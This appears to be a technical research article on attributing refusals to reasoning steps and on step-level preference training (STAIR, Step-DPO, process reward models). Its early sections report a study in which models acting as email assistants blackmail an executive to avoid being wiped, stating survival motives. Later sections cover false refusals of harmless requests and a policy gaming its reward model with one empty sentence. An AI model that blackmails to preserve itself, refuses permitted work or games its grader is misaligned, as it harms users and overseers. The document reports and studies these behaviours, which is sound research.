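Replacing a single sentence can fail to show whether that sentence mattered, because the model may raise the same idea again a few sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that deleted one step, or replaced it with filler, and left the others in place. These experiments revealed little about the roles of different steps, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps.

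Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to deal with such repetition. They studied blackmail instead of refusals. In their test, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. They sorted the sentences by type, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan, or stating a wish to survive.

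When they replaced only one sentence at a time, all the types looked about equally important. They then measured what they call resilience, the number of rounds of resampling that an idea survives:

1. Remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, cut the text at that sentence and resample again.
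4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, and count the rounds.

A new measure of importance uses the same formula as before, but counts only rollouts that no longer contain the idea, meaning that neither the replacement sentence nor any later sentence resembles the original. By this measure, planning sentences stood out. They were hard to remove, and removing them had a large effect on what the model did.

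Stated motives of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. They usually disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. That corresponds to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Adding such sentences to the reasoning also made little difference. A sentence can therefore state a motive for an action without doing much to cause it. Macar and colleagues don't conclude that self-preservation plays no part inside the models, because the experiments tested only the written reasoning.

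Refusals could work in the same way as the planning sentences. Suppose that a model flags a risk in one sentence of its reasoning and later refuses. If we run rollouts from just before that sentence, the model almost never flags the risk at exactly the same point. But 90 percent of the time it does so one sentence later, and then it refuses in 95 percent of cases. In the other 10 percent of rollouts, it never mentions the risk and refuses in only 10 percent of cases. The refusal rate before the flag is therefore

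0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

Suppose the refusal rate after the original flag is 0.97. The value difference is then 0.97 − 0.865 = 0.105. Filtering the replacement sentence by meaning doesn't help, because the replacement already differs from the flag and the same idea returns in the next sentence. If we keep the flag out of the whole chain of thought, the refusal rate is 0.10, so the effect of its content is 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87.

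Both figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. Deleting this one sentence would prevent few refusals, because the later flag acts as a backup cause, like Billy's rock. Stopping the model from mentioning the risk at all would prevent most of them. A search that used only value differences would treat the flag as a minor step, and so might a developer who wanted to know why the model refuses.

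Du and colleagues defend the value difference, the smaller kind of number. Their example is a model that evaluates a logical expression and can reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that computes part of the expression is logically necessary, but its value difference is zero. They consider zero the right score because the step doesn't make the outcome any more predictable. Similarly, a value difference of 0.105 correctly indicates that the refusal was already likely before the flag, but it doesn't measure how much the refusal depends on the idea of risk.

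The larger number, 0.87, may overstate the flag's effect, because rollouts that never mention the risk may differ in other ways. The model might leave out the flag because it has recognized that the request is harmless, which would also make it less likely to refuse. The argument that rollouts amount to an experiment applies to a randomly sampled next step, not to a group of rollouts selected because they never mention the risk later on. Cutting and resampling each time the idea returns reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

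### Sentences the model would not have written

A researcher could also write the replacement by hand, for example by swapping the remark about violence for one about software, and see whether the model still refuses. Macar and colleagues tested whether such edits give reliable results by inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a possible alternative into the reasoning about blackmail. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. They also had the model sample many sentences at the chosen point and used one with the intended meaning.

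Inserting sentences from outside the current chain of thought hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model had sampled at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail completely. This may be because the model ignored the handwritten sentences more often. It carried on as if nothing had happened after about 25 percent of them, but after only 11 percent of the sampled ones.

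A handwritten replacement could therefore make a step look less important than it is. Sampling a replacement from the model avoids this, but a model that misreads the Python question almost every time will rarely produce a step that reads it correctly. This makes persistent false refusals the hardest to study by either method.

### Refusals with no single deciding step

Sometimes many small changes add up to a refusal. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows one mathematical solution in which the chance of a correct answer fell from 89 to 19 percent, though no single step produced a statistically clear drop. Across three models and five sets of problems, 16 rollouts at each point were enough to detect only 2.3 to 24.0 percent of the changes between neighbouring steps. Detecting a change of 5 percentage points, about the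 average in that solution, would take roughly 1,600 rollouts at each point.

The total decline was much easier to detect, so Xiong and colleagues marked the first step at which the chance of success had clearly fallen too far below its starting level. A similar rule could find the point by which a refusal had become likely, but not necessarily the step that contributed most, because the step that passes the threshold may have raised the chance of refusal only slightly.

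Macar and colleagues found another gradual effect in multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and chose chains of thought that led to this answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied more and more of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The longer the copied portion, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices throughout the chain. A request that sounds dangerous might affect the reasoning before a refusal in the same way, in which case no single sentence would be the main cause of the refusal.

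Other decisions are more abrupt. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the model's answer at the end of each step in a range of tasks outside safety. The answer often became fixed in a single step, and later steps did not change its probability. Their method records the answer the model would give at that point, so it could miss an earlier plan that made the answer likely, as in the problem about binary digits.

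### How tree search differs

These experiments and a tree search both let a model continue from partial reasoning, but they differ in how many samples they use, what they replace a step with, and what they measure.

| Work | Samples | What replaces the step | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | 100 rollouts per sentence | A sampled sentence with a different meaning | Final answer to a mathematics problem |
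| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 10 rollouts per sentence | Any sampled sentence | Compliance, from 0 to 1 |
| Macar and colleagues | 100 rollouts per sentence, plus repeated resampling | Sampled text without the original idea | Type of action, such as blackmail |
| Ri and colleagues | 8 or 100 final answers per cut | Nothing; the model answers at the cut | Refusal or compliance |
| Zhang and colleagues (STAIR) | 200 passes per prompt, shared across the tree | Any of four sampled sibling steps | Combined safety and helpfulness reward |

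At 100 rollouts per sentence, an average solution in the mathematics experiments would take more than 14,000 rollouts, compared with 200 passes for a whole STAIR tree. Small samples may be enough to improve a model on average over thousands of prompts, but explaining one refusal requires a good estimate for the particular step that a developer suspects caused it.

The search that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't require the four siblings to differ in meaning, so all four may mention the same risk in different words. A developer could group siblings by meaning before comparing them, as Bogdan and colleagues' filter does for replacements. But grouping wouldn't catch an idea that returns later in a rollout, which would require checking the rollout's text as well as its final answer.

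The outcome matters too. STAIR's reward can fall without any rise in refusals, so the program would have to count refusals separately.

Pooling similar sentences might reduce the number of rollouts needed. In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé and ran only one rollout from each sentence. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the value difference within each group. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had a tiny effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified had some of the strongest effects. The same approach could separate sentences that lead to a refusal from those that only state a decision already reached. However, it estimates the average effect of a kind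 of sentence, which may differ from its effect in a particular refusal.

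## How scored steps become training data

A finished STAIR search leaves a tree in which every step has a score. A program then picks pairs of steps whose scores clearly differ, and training uses only the text of the steps and which one scored higher. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes tree search as a common way to judge steps for such pairs.

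### Choosing the pairs

Zhang and colleagues pair two sibling steps when their values meet both of these conditions:

V(s, z⁺) − V(s, z⁻) > v₀

V(s, z⁺) > v₁

Here, s is the text before both steps, z⁺ is the preferred step, and z⁻ is the rejected one. The first condition requires a clear gap between the two steps. The second requires the better step to be good enough to imitate, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a poor step just because the other was worse.

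Zhang and colleagues don't report either threshold. They adjusted both to collect the number of pairs they wanted, and they don't mention checking how large a gap chance alone could produce. Each usable pair took about 0.47 seconds, according to the final version of their paper, so a 15-second tree yielded roughly 32 pairs.

The reward formula makes a single threshold stricter for false refusals than for harmful help. On a harmless request, full help earns 3 and a bare refusal earns 1. If v₀ is 1, two siblings qualify only when their refusal rates differ by more than 50 percentage points. On a harmful request, a refusal earns 1 and full help earns −3, so a difference of just over 25 points is enough. If the same threshold applied to both kinds of request, pairs that teach the model to refuse harmful requests would have been easier to collect than pairs that teach it to answer harmless ones.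 This could have contributed to STAIR's false refusals, but it is an inference from the formula that Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

The threshold v₁ has to be below 1 to keep steps that lead to bare refusals of harmful requests, but then a step that always causes a false refusal also scores high enough to be preferred. On the Python question, such a step could be chosen over a sibling step if the grader mistook enough of the sibling's helpful answers for unsafe ones.

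### What the loss changes

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is lower when the model's behaviour fits the data better. For one pair, the step-level DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [π(z⁺ | s) / π₀(z⁺ | s)] − β log [π(z⁻ | s) / π₀(z⁻ | s)] )

The expression π(z | s) is the probability that the model in training writes step z after the text s, and π₀(z | s) is the same probability for the model that ran the search. Each ratio measures how much more likely a step has become. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the ratios count, and Zhang and colleagues chose it from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

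At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.2, doubling the probability of the preferred step and halving that of the rejected step lowers the loss to 0.56.

The log-probability of a step is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the loss multiplies every term in that sum by the same factor. If two sibling steps open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, so the comparison begins where the texts diverge. After that point, the loss does not distinguish the inference that changed the outcome from the phrasing around it.

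On the Python question, one sibling might say, "I need to be careful here. The user wants to kill something." The other might say, "This is a common programming task. The user wants to stop a program." If the second scores higher, training makes both the cautious opening and the misreading less likely. Other pairs can correct this, but only if the search also produces cautious openings followed by the right reading.

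STAIR's blocks make the problem larger because one block can contain several parts. In one training example that Zhang and colleagues published with their code, the user asks for a poison to kill their boss. The first block of the response, titled "Problem Analysis", restates the request, calls it illegal and unethical, describes it as highly sensitive and announces a direct refusal. If such a block scored higher than the alternative in a search, step-level DPO would raise the probability of all four parts, although recognizing the intent to kill might be enough to justify the refusal.

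Zhang and colleagues also add an ordinary imitation loss, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the block format. This loss rewards reproducing text, so it doesn't separate a reason from its wording either.

The DPO loss does not include the size of the value gap within a pair, so a pair that barely passes the threshold starts with the same weight as one with the largest possible gap. *CPL* (2024), which searches over plans for solving a problem, adds estimates of the value gap to the loss because the gaps vary so much between pairs.

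*GPO* (2025) gives a theorem about what step-level DPO learns in an ideal case, where the reference model writes both siblings and the true value difference decides which is preferred. The best model under the loss then maximizes the log probability of each step, weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the step's value difference. For the model that misreads "kill" one third of the time, the value difference is −1.10 for the misreading and 0.55 for the correct reading. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the weights are 0.33 and 1.73, so the correct reading counts about five times as much.

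Even perfect scores would therefore train the model to avoid accurate steps that lower the value, such as the earlier warning about unsaved work.

### How chance creates pairs

Real scores also contain sampling error. If a step leads to full help half the time and a bare refusal the other half, individual rewards on the 1-to-3 scale have a standard deviation of 1. With eight rollouts, the standard error of the step's value is 1/√8, or about 0.35. The standard error of the difference between two such sibling steps is 0.5.

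If four siblings are equally good, each with even odds of a refusal, an ideal method would form no pairs from them. With one rollout each, all four lead to help or all four lead to refusal 12.5 percent of the time, and only then do they get the same score. The other 87.5 percent of the time, at least one sibling scores 3 and at least one scores 1.

That is the largest possible gap between help and refusal, so any threshold v₀ low enough to admit a real pair of this kind will also admit the accidental one. On average, three of the six pairs among the four siblings will have this gap.

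More rollouts help, as the following calculation for four identical siblings with even odds shows.

| Rollouts after each sibling | Standard error of each value | Chance that some pair differs by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4% |

Sixteen rollouts after each of four siblings come to 64, almost a third of the 200 passes that STAIR makes through a whole tree.

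When the siblings do differ, chance can reverse their order. If one leads to refusal 30 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, a single rollout each gives them different scores 54 percent of the time, and in 22 percent of those cases the worse step gets the better score. With eight rollouts each and a minimum gap of 1, fewer than 1 percent of the selected pairs are reversed.

Random errors do less damage to training than one might expect from these figures. If two steps are equally good, each is equally likely to win, so the accidental preferences don't consistently favour one kind of step and largely cancel over thousands of prompts. They still waste computation and dilute the useful pairs. Errors can't cancel in a single pair, however, so anyone reading one to find out why the model refused could be misled.

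### Uneven visits

STAIR's search extends a step only on its second visit. So if a step has no continuations when the search ends and isn't a final answer, its score comes from exactly one rollout. In a tree where each extended step has four continuations, about three quarters of the steps have none. Most scores in the tree therefore belong either to final answers or to steps followed by a single sampled answer.

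UCB1, the selection rule, also corrects lucky scores sooner than unlucky ones. Suppose four sibling steps each lead to a helpful answer 90 percent of the time, but the first answer sampled after one of them is a refusal. That step scores 1, while the others average about 2.8. With STAIR's settings, the program won't try the unlucky step again until it has visited the preceding text nearly 30 times. A step with a lucky first answer gets more rollouts, which soon correct its score. Even with steps this reliable, the first four rollouts include both a refusal and a helpful answer about a third of the time.

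A more serious error comes from comparing a heavily searched step with a lightly searched one. In the earlier example, the remark that killing is violent has a value of 1.5 when the model continues freely, but the search finds its one good continuation and raises the average to 2.7. A sibling step has a value of 2.0 because the model helps half the time whichever continuation follows, so searching can't raise its value. The sibling is the better step for the model as it stands, yet the search scores it lower. Repeating the search wouldn't cancel this error, because the selection rule would favour the remark again.

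The higher score, 2.7, may be a fair forecast if training succeeds. The same tree also supplies pairs that teach the model to choose the good continuation, so after successful training the remark will cause fewer refusals than before. The score is still a poor explanation of the refusals the model produced before training.

A minimum number of visits would remove the pairs that depend on one or two answers. Zhang and colleagues don't mention one in the paper. In the documentation released with their code, they mention several strategies for building the training data but give no thresholds or minimum visit count.

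### Pairs for the process reward model

For their PRM, Zhang and colleagues used about 70,000 pairs from the trees of all three rounds. Some compare complete responses. Others compare partial solutions to the same request with the same number of steps, which need not share a parent, meaning the text just before the last step. The loss is

−log σ( r(a) − r(b) )

where r is the grader's score, a is the preferred partial solution and b is the rejected one. Zheng and colleagues contrast pairwise losses like this one with pointwise losses, which train a grader to match a label for each step. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score would leave it unchanged.

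The following invented traces, both about the Python question, end with the same sentence.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The user wants to stop a running program. | The user wants to kill something. |
| Value after step 1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Step 2 | I should check whether this could hurt anyone. | I should check whether this could hurt anyone. |
| Value after step 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
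| Value difference of step 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Trace A is preferred in this pair, with a gap of 1.6 that comes entirely from step 1. The check is the same sentence in both traces, but it slightly increased the chance of refusal in A and slightly reduced it in B. It therefore appears in the preferred trace, where it did harm, and in the rejected trace, where it helped.

The grader reads the whole partial solution, so it can learn that the first step matters. In this pair, it has to use the first step to tell the solutions apart because their last sentences are identical. In most pairs the last steps differ too, so a grader could reduce its loss by responding to either difference. Someone who treats the score after step 2 as a score for step 2 alone could then blame the check in step 2 for the misreading in step 1.

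This matters less if the PRM is used to choose between whole answers. When a Llama model trained once wrote four answers and the PRM chose one, Zhang and colleagues measured a StrongReject goodness score of 0.7384. Choosing by the model's own ratings scored almost the same, and on AlpacaEval the PRM did about one percentage point better. So the PRM was useful for choosing answers, which doesn't require it to assign credit correctly within them.

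### Step pairs against whole answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on pairs of steps was better than training on full answers. They started from the Llama model after format training and trained three versions on the same number of samples from the same search trees. They trained one to imitate good full answers, one with DPO on pairs of full answers, and one with DPO on pairs of sibling steps.

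| Training | StrongReject goodness | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | GSM8k | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format training only | 0.6536 | 85.50% | 86.05% | 31.21% |
| Imitation of full answers | 0.6222 | 87.00% | 85.29% | 28.10% |
| DPO on full answers | 0.6663 | 92.50% | 86.50% | 32.87% |
| DPO on sibling steps | 0.6955 | 94.00% | 86.81% | 34.48% |

Step pairs performed best on all four tests, while imitation made the model easier to jailbreak than before. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of step pairs to finer-grained supervision. That is plausible because sibling steps share all their earlier text, so the loss can concentrate on one choice, whereas two full answers may differ in every sentence.

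But the comparison changes the unit of training without testing whether the labels identify the right step. Both kinds of DPO used rewards from the same grader. Step pairs could perform better because they put more of the training on the early choices that shape an answer, even if many labels were wrong. A useful control would keep the sibling pairs and reverse a known share of the labels. If performance barely changed, good results would be weak evidence that the original labels were accurate.

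The table also leaves out harmless XSTest prompts. On a harmless request, one method might attribute the refusal to every step that mentions violence, and another only to steps that misread the request. The two methods might do equally well on these four tests but differ greatly on false refusals.

Repeating the search made a larger difference than pairing steps did. Training once on pairs from all the prompts gave a StrongReject score of 0.7342, while three rounds, each with new trees from the latest model, gave 0.8798. The pairs depend on what the model would write next, so they become outdated as training changes the model. New trees also let the model train on mistakes it still makes.

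### Starting from the first mistake

Researchers can also choose the rejected step by looking for an error instead of using step values. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics in *Step-DPO*. They collected solutions with wrong answers and had a person or GPT-4 check each one line by line up to the first mistake, which became the rejected step. The model then wrote several new continuations from just before that step, and the first step of one that reached the right answer became the preferred step.

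A right answer can follow a wrong step, so Lai and colleagues also describe using a person or GPT-4 to remove pairs whose preferred step is faulty. They argue that ordinary DPO lowers the probability of a whole failed solution, including the correct steps before the mistake. Step-DPO uses the same form of loss but applies it only to the step where the reasoning went wrong.

With 5,000 training pairs, ordinary DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH test from 61.7 to 62.5 percent, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 54.8 percent and reached 55.0 percent with DPO and 55.8 percent with Step-DPO. The smaller model did slightly better with preferred steps it wrote itself than with corrections by GPT-4, which brought it to 55.1 percent.

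Finding the right step doesn't isolate the error inside it. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a model has to find the smallest positive number that leaves the same remainder as −2505 when divided by 12. In the rejected step, the model plans to add 12 repeatedly until the result is positive, but miscalculates −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divides by 12 instead and gets the correct answer, 3. The plan to add 12s was sound and only the arithmetic was wrong, but training on this pair of steps lowers the probability of both.

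Step-DPO would reject different steps than STAIR if it were applied to refusals. In the example about unsaved work, a reviewer would accept the warning as true and mark the next step as wrong, because it infers that the model can't help at all. STAIR's values would penalize the warning instead. Step-DPO would better teach the model to reason about small risks, but it would need a reviewer who could tell which inferences the safety policy allows.

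Later methods often return to automatic scores. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) points out that Step-DPO trains only on the first wrong step, and uses a PRM to reward every step. *CPL* accepts that pairs based on the first error may be more accurate, but argues that collecting them explores too few ways of reasoning.

Training called "Step-DPO" doesn't always use errors that someone marked. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) runs what it calls Step-DPO with labels from the Math-Shepherd grader, so its pairs have the same problems as rollout labels.

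### Tree search pairs in mathematics

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe the method most similar to STAIR's procedure and apply it to mathematics and commonsense reasoning. At each depth of the tree, they choose one group of sibling steps and pair the highest-value step with the lowest-value step. They choose groups whose parent has many visits and whose siblings have widely different visit counts.

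Taking the highest and lowest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the gap. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy and allow for it in the loss. They mix the ordinary loss for each pair with the loss for the same pair in reverse. The weight on the reversed version is

α = N⁻ / (N⁺ + N⁻)

where N⁺ and N⁻ are the visits to the preferred and rejected steps. If the search visited the preferred step 12 times and the rejected one 3 times, α is 0.2, so the label gets 80 percent of the weight. With equal visits α is one half, and the loss favours neither step. This would neutralize the accidental pairs among four siblings with one rollout each.

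But α depends on the ratio of visits, so two visits against one gives the same α as 200 against 100, despite providing much less evidence. The search also sends more visits to steps that score well early, so an early error can increase the apparent confidence in the label.

On MATH, training on step pairs gave no advantage when the search lacked reference solutions. The resulting model scored 32.2 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for one trained on whole answers with a similar amount of computation. With reference solutions, the model trained on step pairs scored 34.7 percent. Xie and colleagues connect this improvement to the accuracy of the training signals, which rose from 81.2 to 97.9 percent when the search had the solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, training on step pairs did slightly better than training on whole answers, with 76.4 percent against 75.3.

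The part of the score based on the model's own judgment was especially weak on MATH. Without an example answer to consult, the model scored 48.1 at ranking right above wrong, where guessing scores 50. Having an example answer raised this to 76.6. STAIR's model also grades itself without an answer key, although judging whether a reply is safe may be easier than checking competition mathematics.

### Testing the labels

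The training-signal accuracy in mathematics concerns correctness, so it doesn't show how much each step changed the outcome. *CausalFlow* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It replaces a candidate step in an AI agent's failed run, reruns everything after it, and keeps the original and replacement steps as a training pair if the run then succeeds. It found a successful replacement for 42.7 percent of the failed runs across more than 3,000 problems in mathematics, programming, question answering and medical browsing.

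When replacing a step changes the result once, the change may be due to chance. If a model refuses half the time after a certain step, rerunning it from that same step after a refusal will produce help half the time. Showing that the replacement mattered requires repeated runs after both versions of the step.

No published study appears to have made that comparison for the pairs from STAIR, Step-DPO or the tree search of Xie and colleagues. For STAIR, it would take fairly little compute. Researchers could draw 200 pairs at random and run 100 fresh rollouts after each step, sampling freely from the model that built the tree. Those 40,000 rollouts would match the number of search passes for 200 prompts, and each training round used at least 10,000 prompts. The standard error of each difference would be at most 0.14 on the scale from help to refusal, small enough to show how many of the large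 gaps were real and how many pairs ranked the wrong step higher.

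## Whether training punishes wording instead of reasoning

The program that computes a rollout score never reads the step, so a step can't score lower just because it sounds alarming. Its wording can still affect training if it changes what the model writes next, if it appears with low scores so often that a trained model learns the pattern, or if it carries over into the final answer, which the grader reads.

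### How wording can affect a score

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the model writes, "Killing can mean violence, but here it means ending a program." The model has identified a risk and correctly dismissed it. In a sibling step, it writes only, "The user wants to end a program." In this invented example, the model refuses in 40 percent of rollouts after the first version and 5 percent after the second, because mentioning violence makes it more likely to write another worried sentence. With STAIR's rewards of 3 for full help and 1 for a bare refusal, the values are 2.2 and 2.9. The wording affects how often this model refuses, and the values measure that effect correctly. Real models can be just as sensitive, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found two openings with nearly the same meaning that led to opposite outcomes.

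A PRM could penalize mentions of violence even if they had no effect on the rollouts. Reasoning that leads to a false refusal often mentions violence or danger, so such words may be more common in low-scoring steps. Suppose a search on harmless requests produces 1,000 pairs. In 550 of them only the rejected step mentions violence, in 50 only the preferred step does, and in the other 400 both or neither do. A PRM that responded only to mentions of violence would rank 550 pairs correctly and guess on 400, for an accuracy of about 75 percent. It would also give a low score to the step that mentions violence to dismiss the risk, even if that step always led to help.

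*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes shortcuts of this kind in reward models for whole answers. If most of the preferred answers in the training data agree with the user, the reward model can learn to favour agreement itself and then rank answers badly when the better one disagrees. Length and tone can become shortcuts in the same way. Comparing sibling steps offers some protection because everything before them is identical, but STAIR's PRM also learned from pairs without a shared parent, in which an alarming word could appear anywhere. Harmful requests have the opposite effect, since a step that mentions violence may then lead to a well-rewarded refusal. Whether a PRM trained on both kinds of request learns when the word matters depends on which requests its developers included.

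The grader's rating of the final answer is a separate problem. Suppose the model gives full instructions after a step that mentions violence, but opens with "Sorry, that phrase always sounds grim." After the plainer step, it gives the same instructions with no apology. If the grader rates the two answers differently, back-propagation carries that difference into the steps' value estimates.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether apologies sway language models when they judge safety. They added an apology to the start of existing answers and asked 11 models whether the original or the altered version was safer. The correct response was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, Command R preferred the original by 49, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. When the judges compared answers from two different models,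 adding an apology to one answer moved the result by at most 15 points. These findings may not carry over to STAIR, because the judges date from 2023 and 2024 and STAIR's prompt rates one answer at a time instead of comparing two. But STAIR's additional rule for clearly risky questions checks for the word "sorry", so STAIR is designed to be somewhat sensitive to apologies.

### What PRMs do with wording in mathematics

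The direct tests of how PRMs respond to wording come from mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited thousands of solutions and measured how the scores of two open PRMs changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Some edits changed only the style, while others broke the reasoning or its connection to the question, for example by attaching the solution to an unrelated problem.

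| Edit | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

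The first four edits barely changed the scores, which counts against any simple claim that PRMs judge wording instead of reasoning. The other rows show more serious failures. The Qwen PRM scored solutions almost as highly without a question as with one. According to the paper's text, the Skywork PRM caught most of the unrelated questions and the Qwen PRM missed most of them, but the averages suggest the opposite, so it isn't clear which did better.

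Wording mattered much more once a model was trained against the scores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on competition problems, using only the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM as its reward. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never went much above 4 percent. The researchers then rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, which lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had averaged 0.246 before training, so rephrasing removed 43 percent of the gain.

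When the Qwen PRM supplied the reward, the model learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The sentence contained no mistake, so the PRM gave it a perfect score.

A PRM's scores can therefore be unaffected by style in ordinary solutions and still be too high for certain phrases, which a model learns to use during training. The contrast may be partly due to the PRMs, because the editing experiment used a larger Skywork model than the training experiment did. But *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a similar drift on problems with images. Models trained on step scores began to write cautious analyses and short responses, which contained little that the PRM would score low.

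In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) disagree with the finding that style hardly matters. When they lengthened the steps of existing solutions, by repeating them or having a language model rewrite them more wordily, the scores rose. In a manual check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95.3 percent had kept their meaning. Tiwari and colleagues had found that wordier versions scored very slightly lower, so the effect probably depends on the PRM and the kind of rewriting.

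Even a small length bias can affect which solution a PRM chooses when the solutions are nearly identical. Zheng and colleagues had a PRM choose among 16 solutions to each problem, half of them lengthened. After they corrected its scores for length, the accuracy of its choices rose from 57.9 to 61.5 percent on solutions by a Llama model.

The most common error in grading mathematical reasoning may be giving bad steps too much credit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen PRM accepted 95 percent of the correct steps in one benchmark, but also 69 percent of the wrong ones. Another grader, GenPRM-7B, accepted only 26 percent of the wrong steps, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

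Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73 percent of the steps are correct, but only 14 percent of the complete solutions are. They retrained the Qwen PRM on pairs of right and wrong steps that followed the same text. The retrained model accepted 47 percent of the wrong steps, and the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4 to 13 percent. The researchers describe the accepted errors as plausible and fluent, but they didn't vary the wording, and a PRM that accepted too many steps of every kind would produce similar figures.

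If safety PRMs behave the same way, they may be more likely to approve a smooth but unjustified sentence, such as "Declining is the responsible choice here", than to punish an alarming one. This is a guess by analogy, and it may not hold, because none of the style edits introduced alarming words and mathematics may have no phrase that predicts a wrong answer as well as "violence" might predict a refusal.

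### Alarming words in harmless requests

Research on false refusals has studied frightening words in users' requests, but not in models' reasoning. In 2024, OR-Bench extended the idea behind XSTest to about 80,000 prompts, and researchers often use a difficult subset of 1,319 that look harmful but aren't. Refusal rates on these sets can't show how much a particular word contributes to a refusal, because the prompts differ in many ways.

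Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and found the word in each that pushed the model's internal state furthest towards refusal. Replacing that word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

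Another experiment added words to 20 harmless prompts that one Qwen model originally refused less than 1 percent of the time. When the added word was one of the ten that the model reacted to most strongly, mainly sexual and violent terms, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In nearly every refusal, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the word may have changed what the user seemed to want. The synonym experiment avoids this problem if the synonyms kept the original meaning, but only language models, not people, checked that they did.

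The models differed considerably in which words they reacted to, so a developer would have to test each model rather than rely on a list of trigger words from another. The Qwen models answered with their reasoning turned off, and the experiments didn't test whether a frightening word in a model's own chain of thought has a similar effect. It might, since the model reads that text too.

Such associations can come from safety training even when every label is correct. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that a harmful request usually contains harmless parts, and that training a model to refuse the request links those parts to refusal too. They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from a set of training requests, for example by changing a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into one about opening it legally to retrieve them. Before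 safety training, one Llama model refused 4 percent of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71 percent when harmless examples made up most of the training objective.

Those rates don't prove that the model was reacting to the remnants specifically. In another experiment, the same model refused 96 percent of grade-school math problems after safety training, even though the training included about 22,000 general harmless examples. Better evidence is that refusals fell from 71 to 45 percent as Xue and colleagues paraphrased the remnants to be less like the original requests.

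Replacing the 22,000 general examples with 248 based on the remnants also reduced refusals, to 1 percent on the mathematics problems and from almost 100 to 59 percent on the difficult OR-Bench prompts. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at or below 8 percent on three tests. The model seems to learn the difference much better from harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones than from many unrelated ones.

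### When the wording really is the cause

In the Python example, the step that mentions violence is sound, but its lower score correctly identifies it as the cause of the refusal. As with the accurate warning about unsaved work, step-level DPO would make the sentence less likely without correcting the model's reaction to it. The model may still refuse if a worrying phrase reaches it some other way, perhaps in a document the user pastes in.

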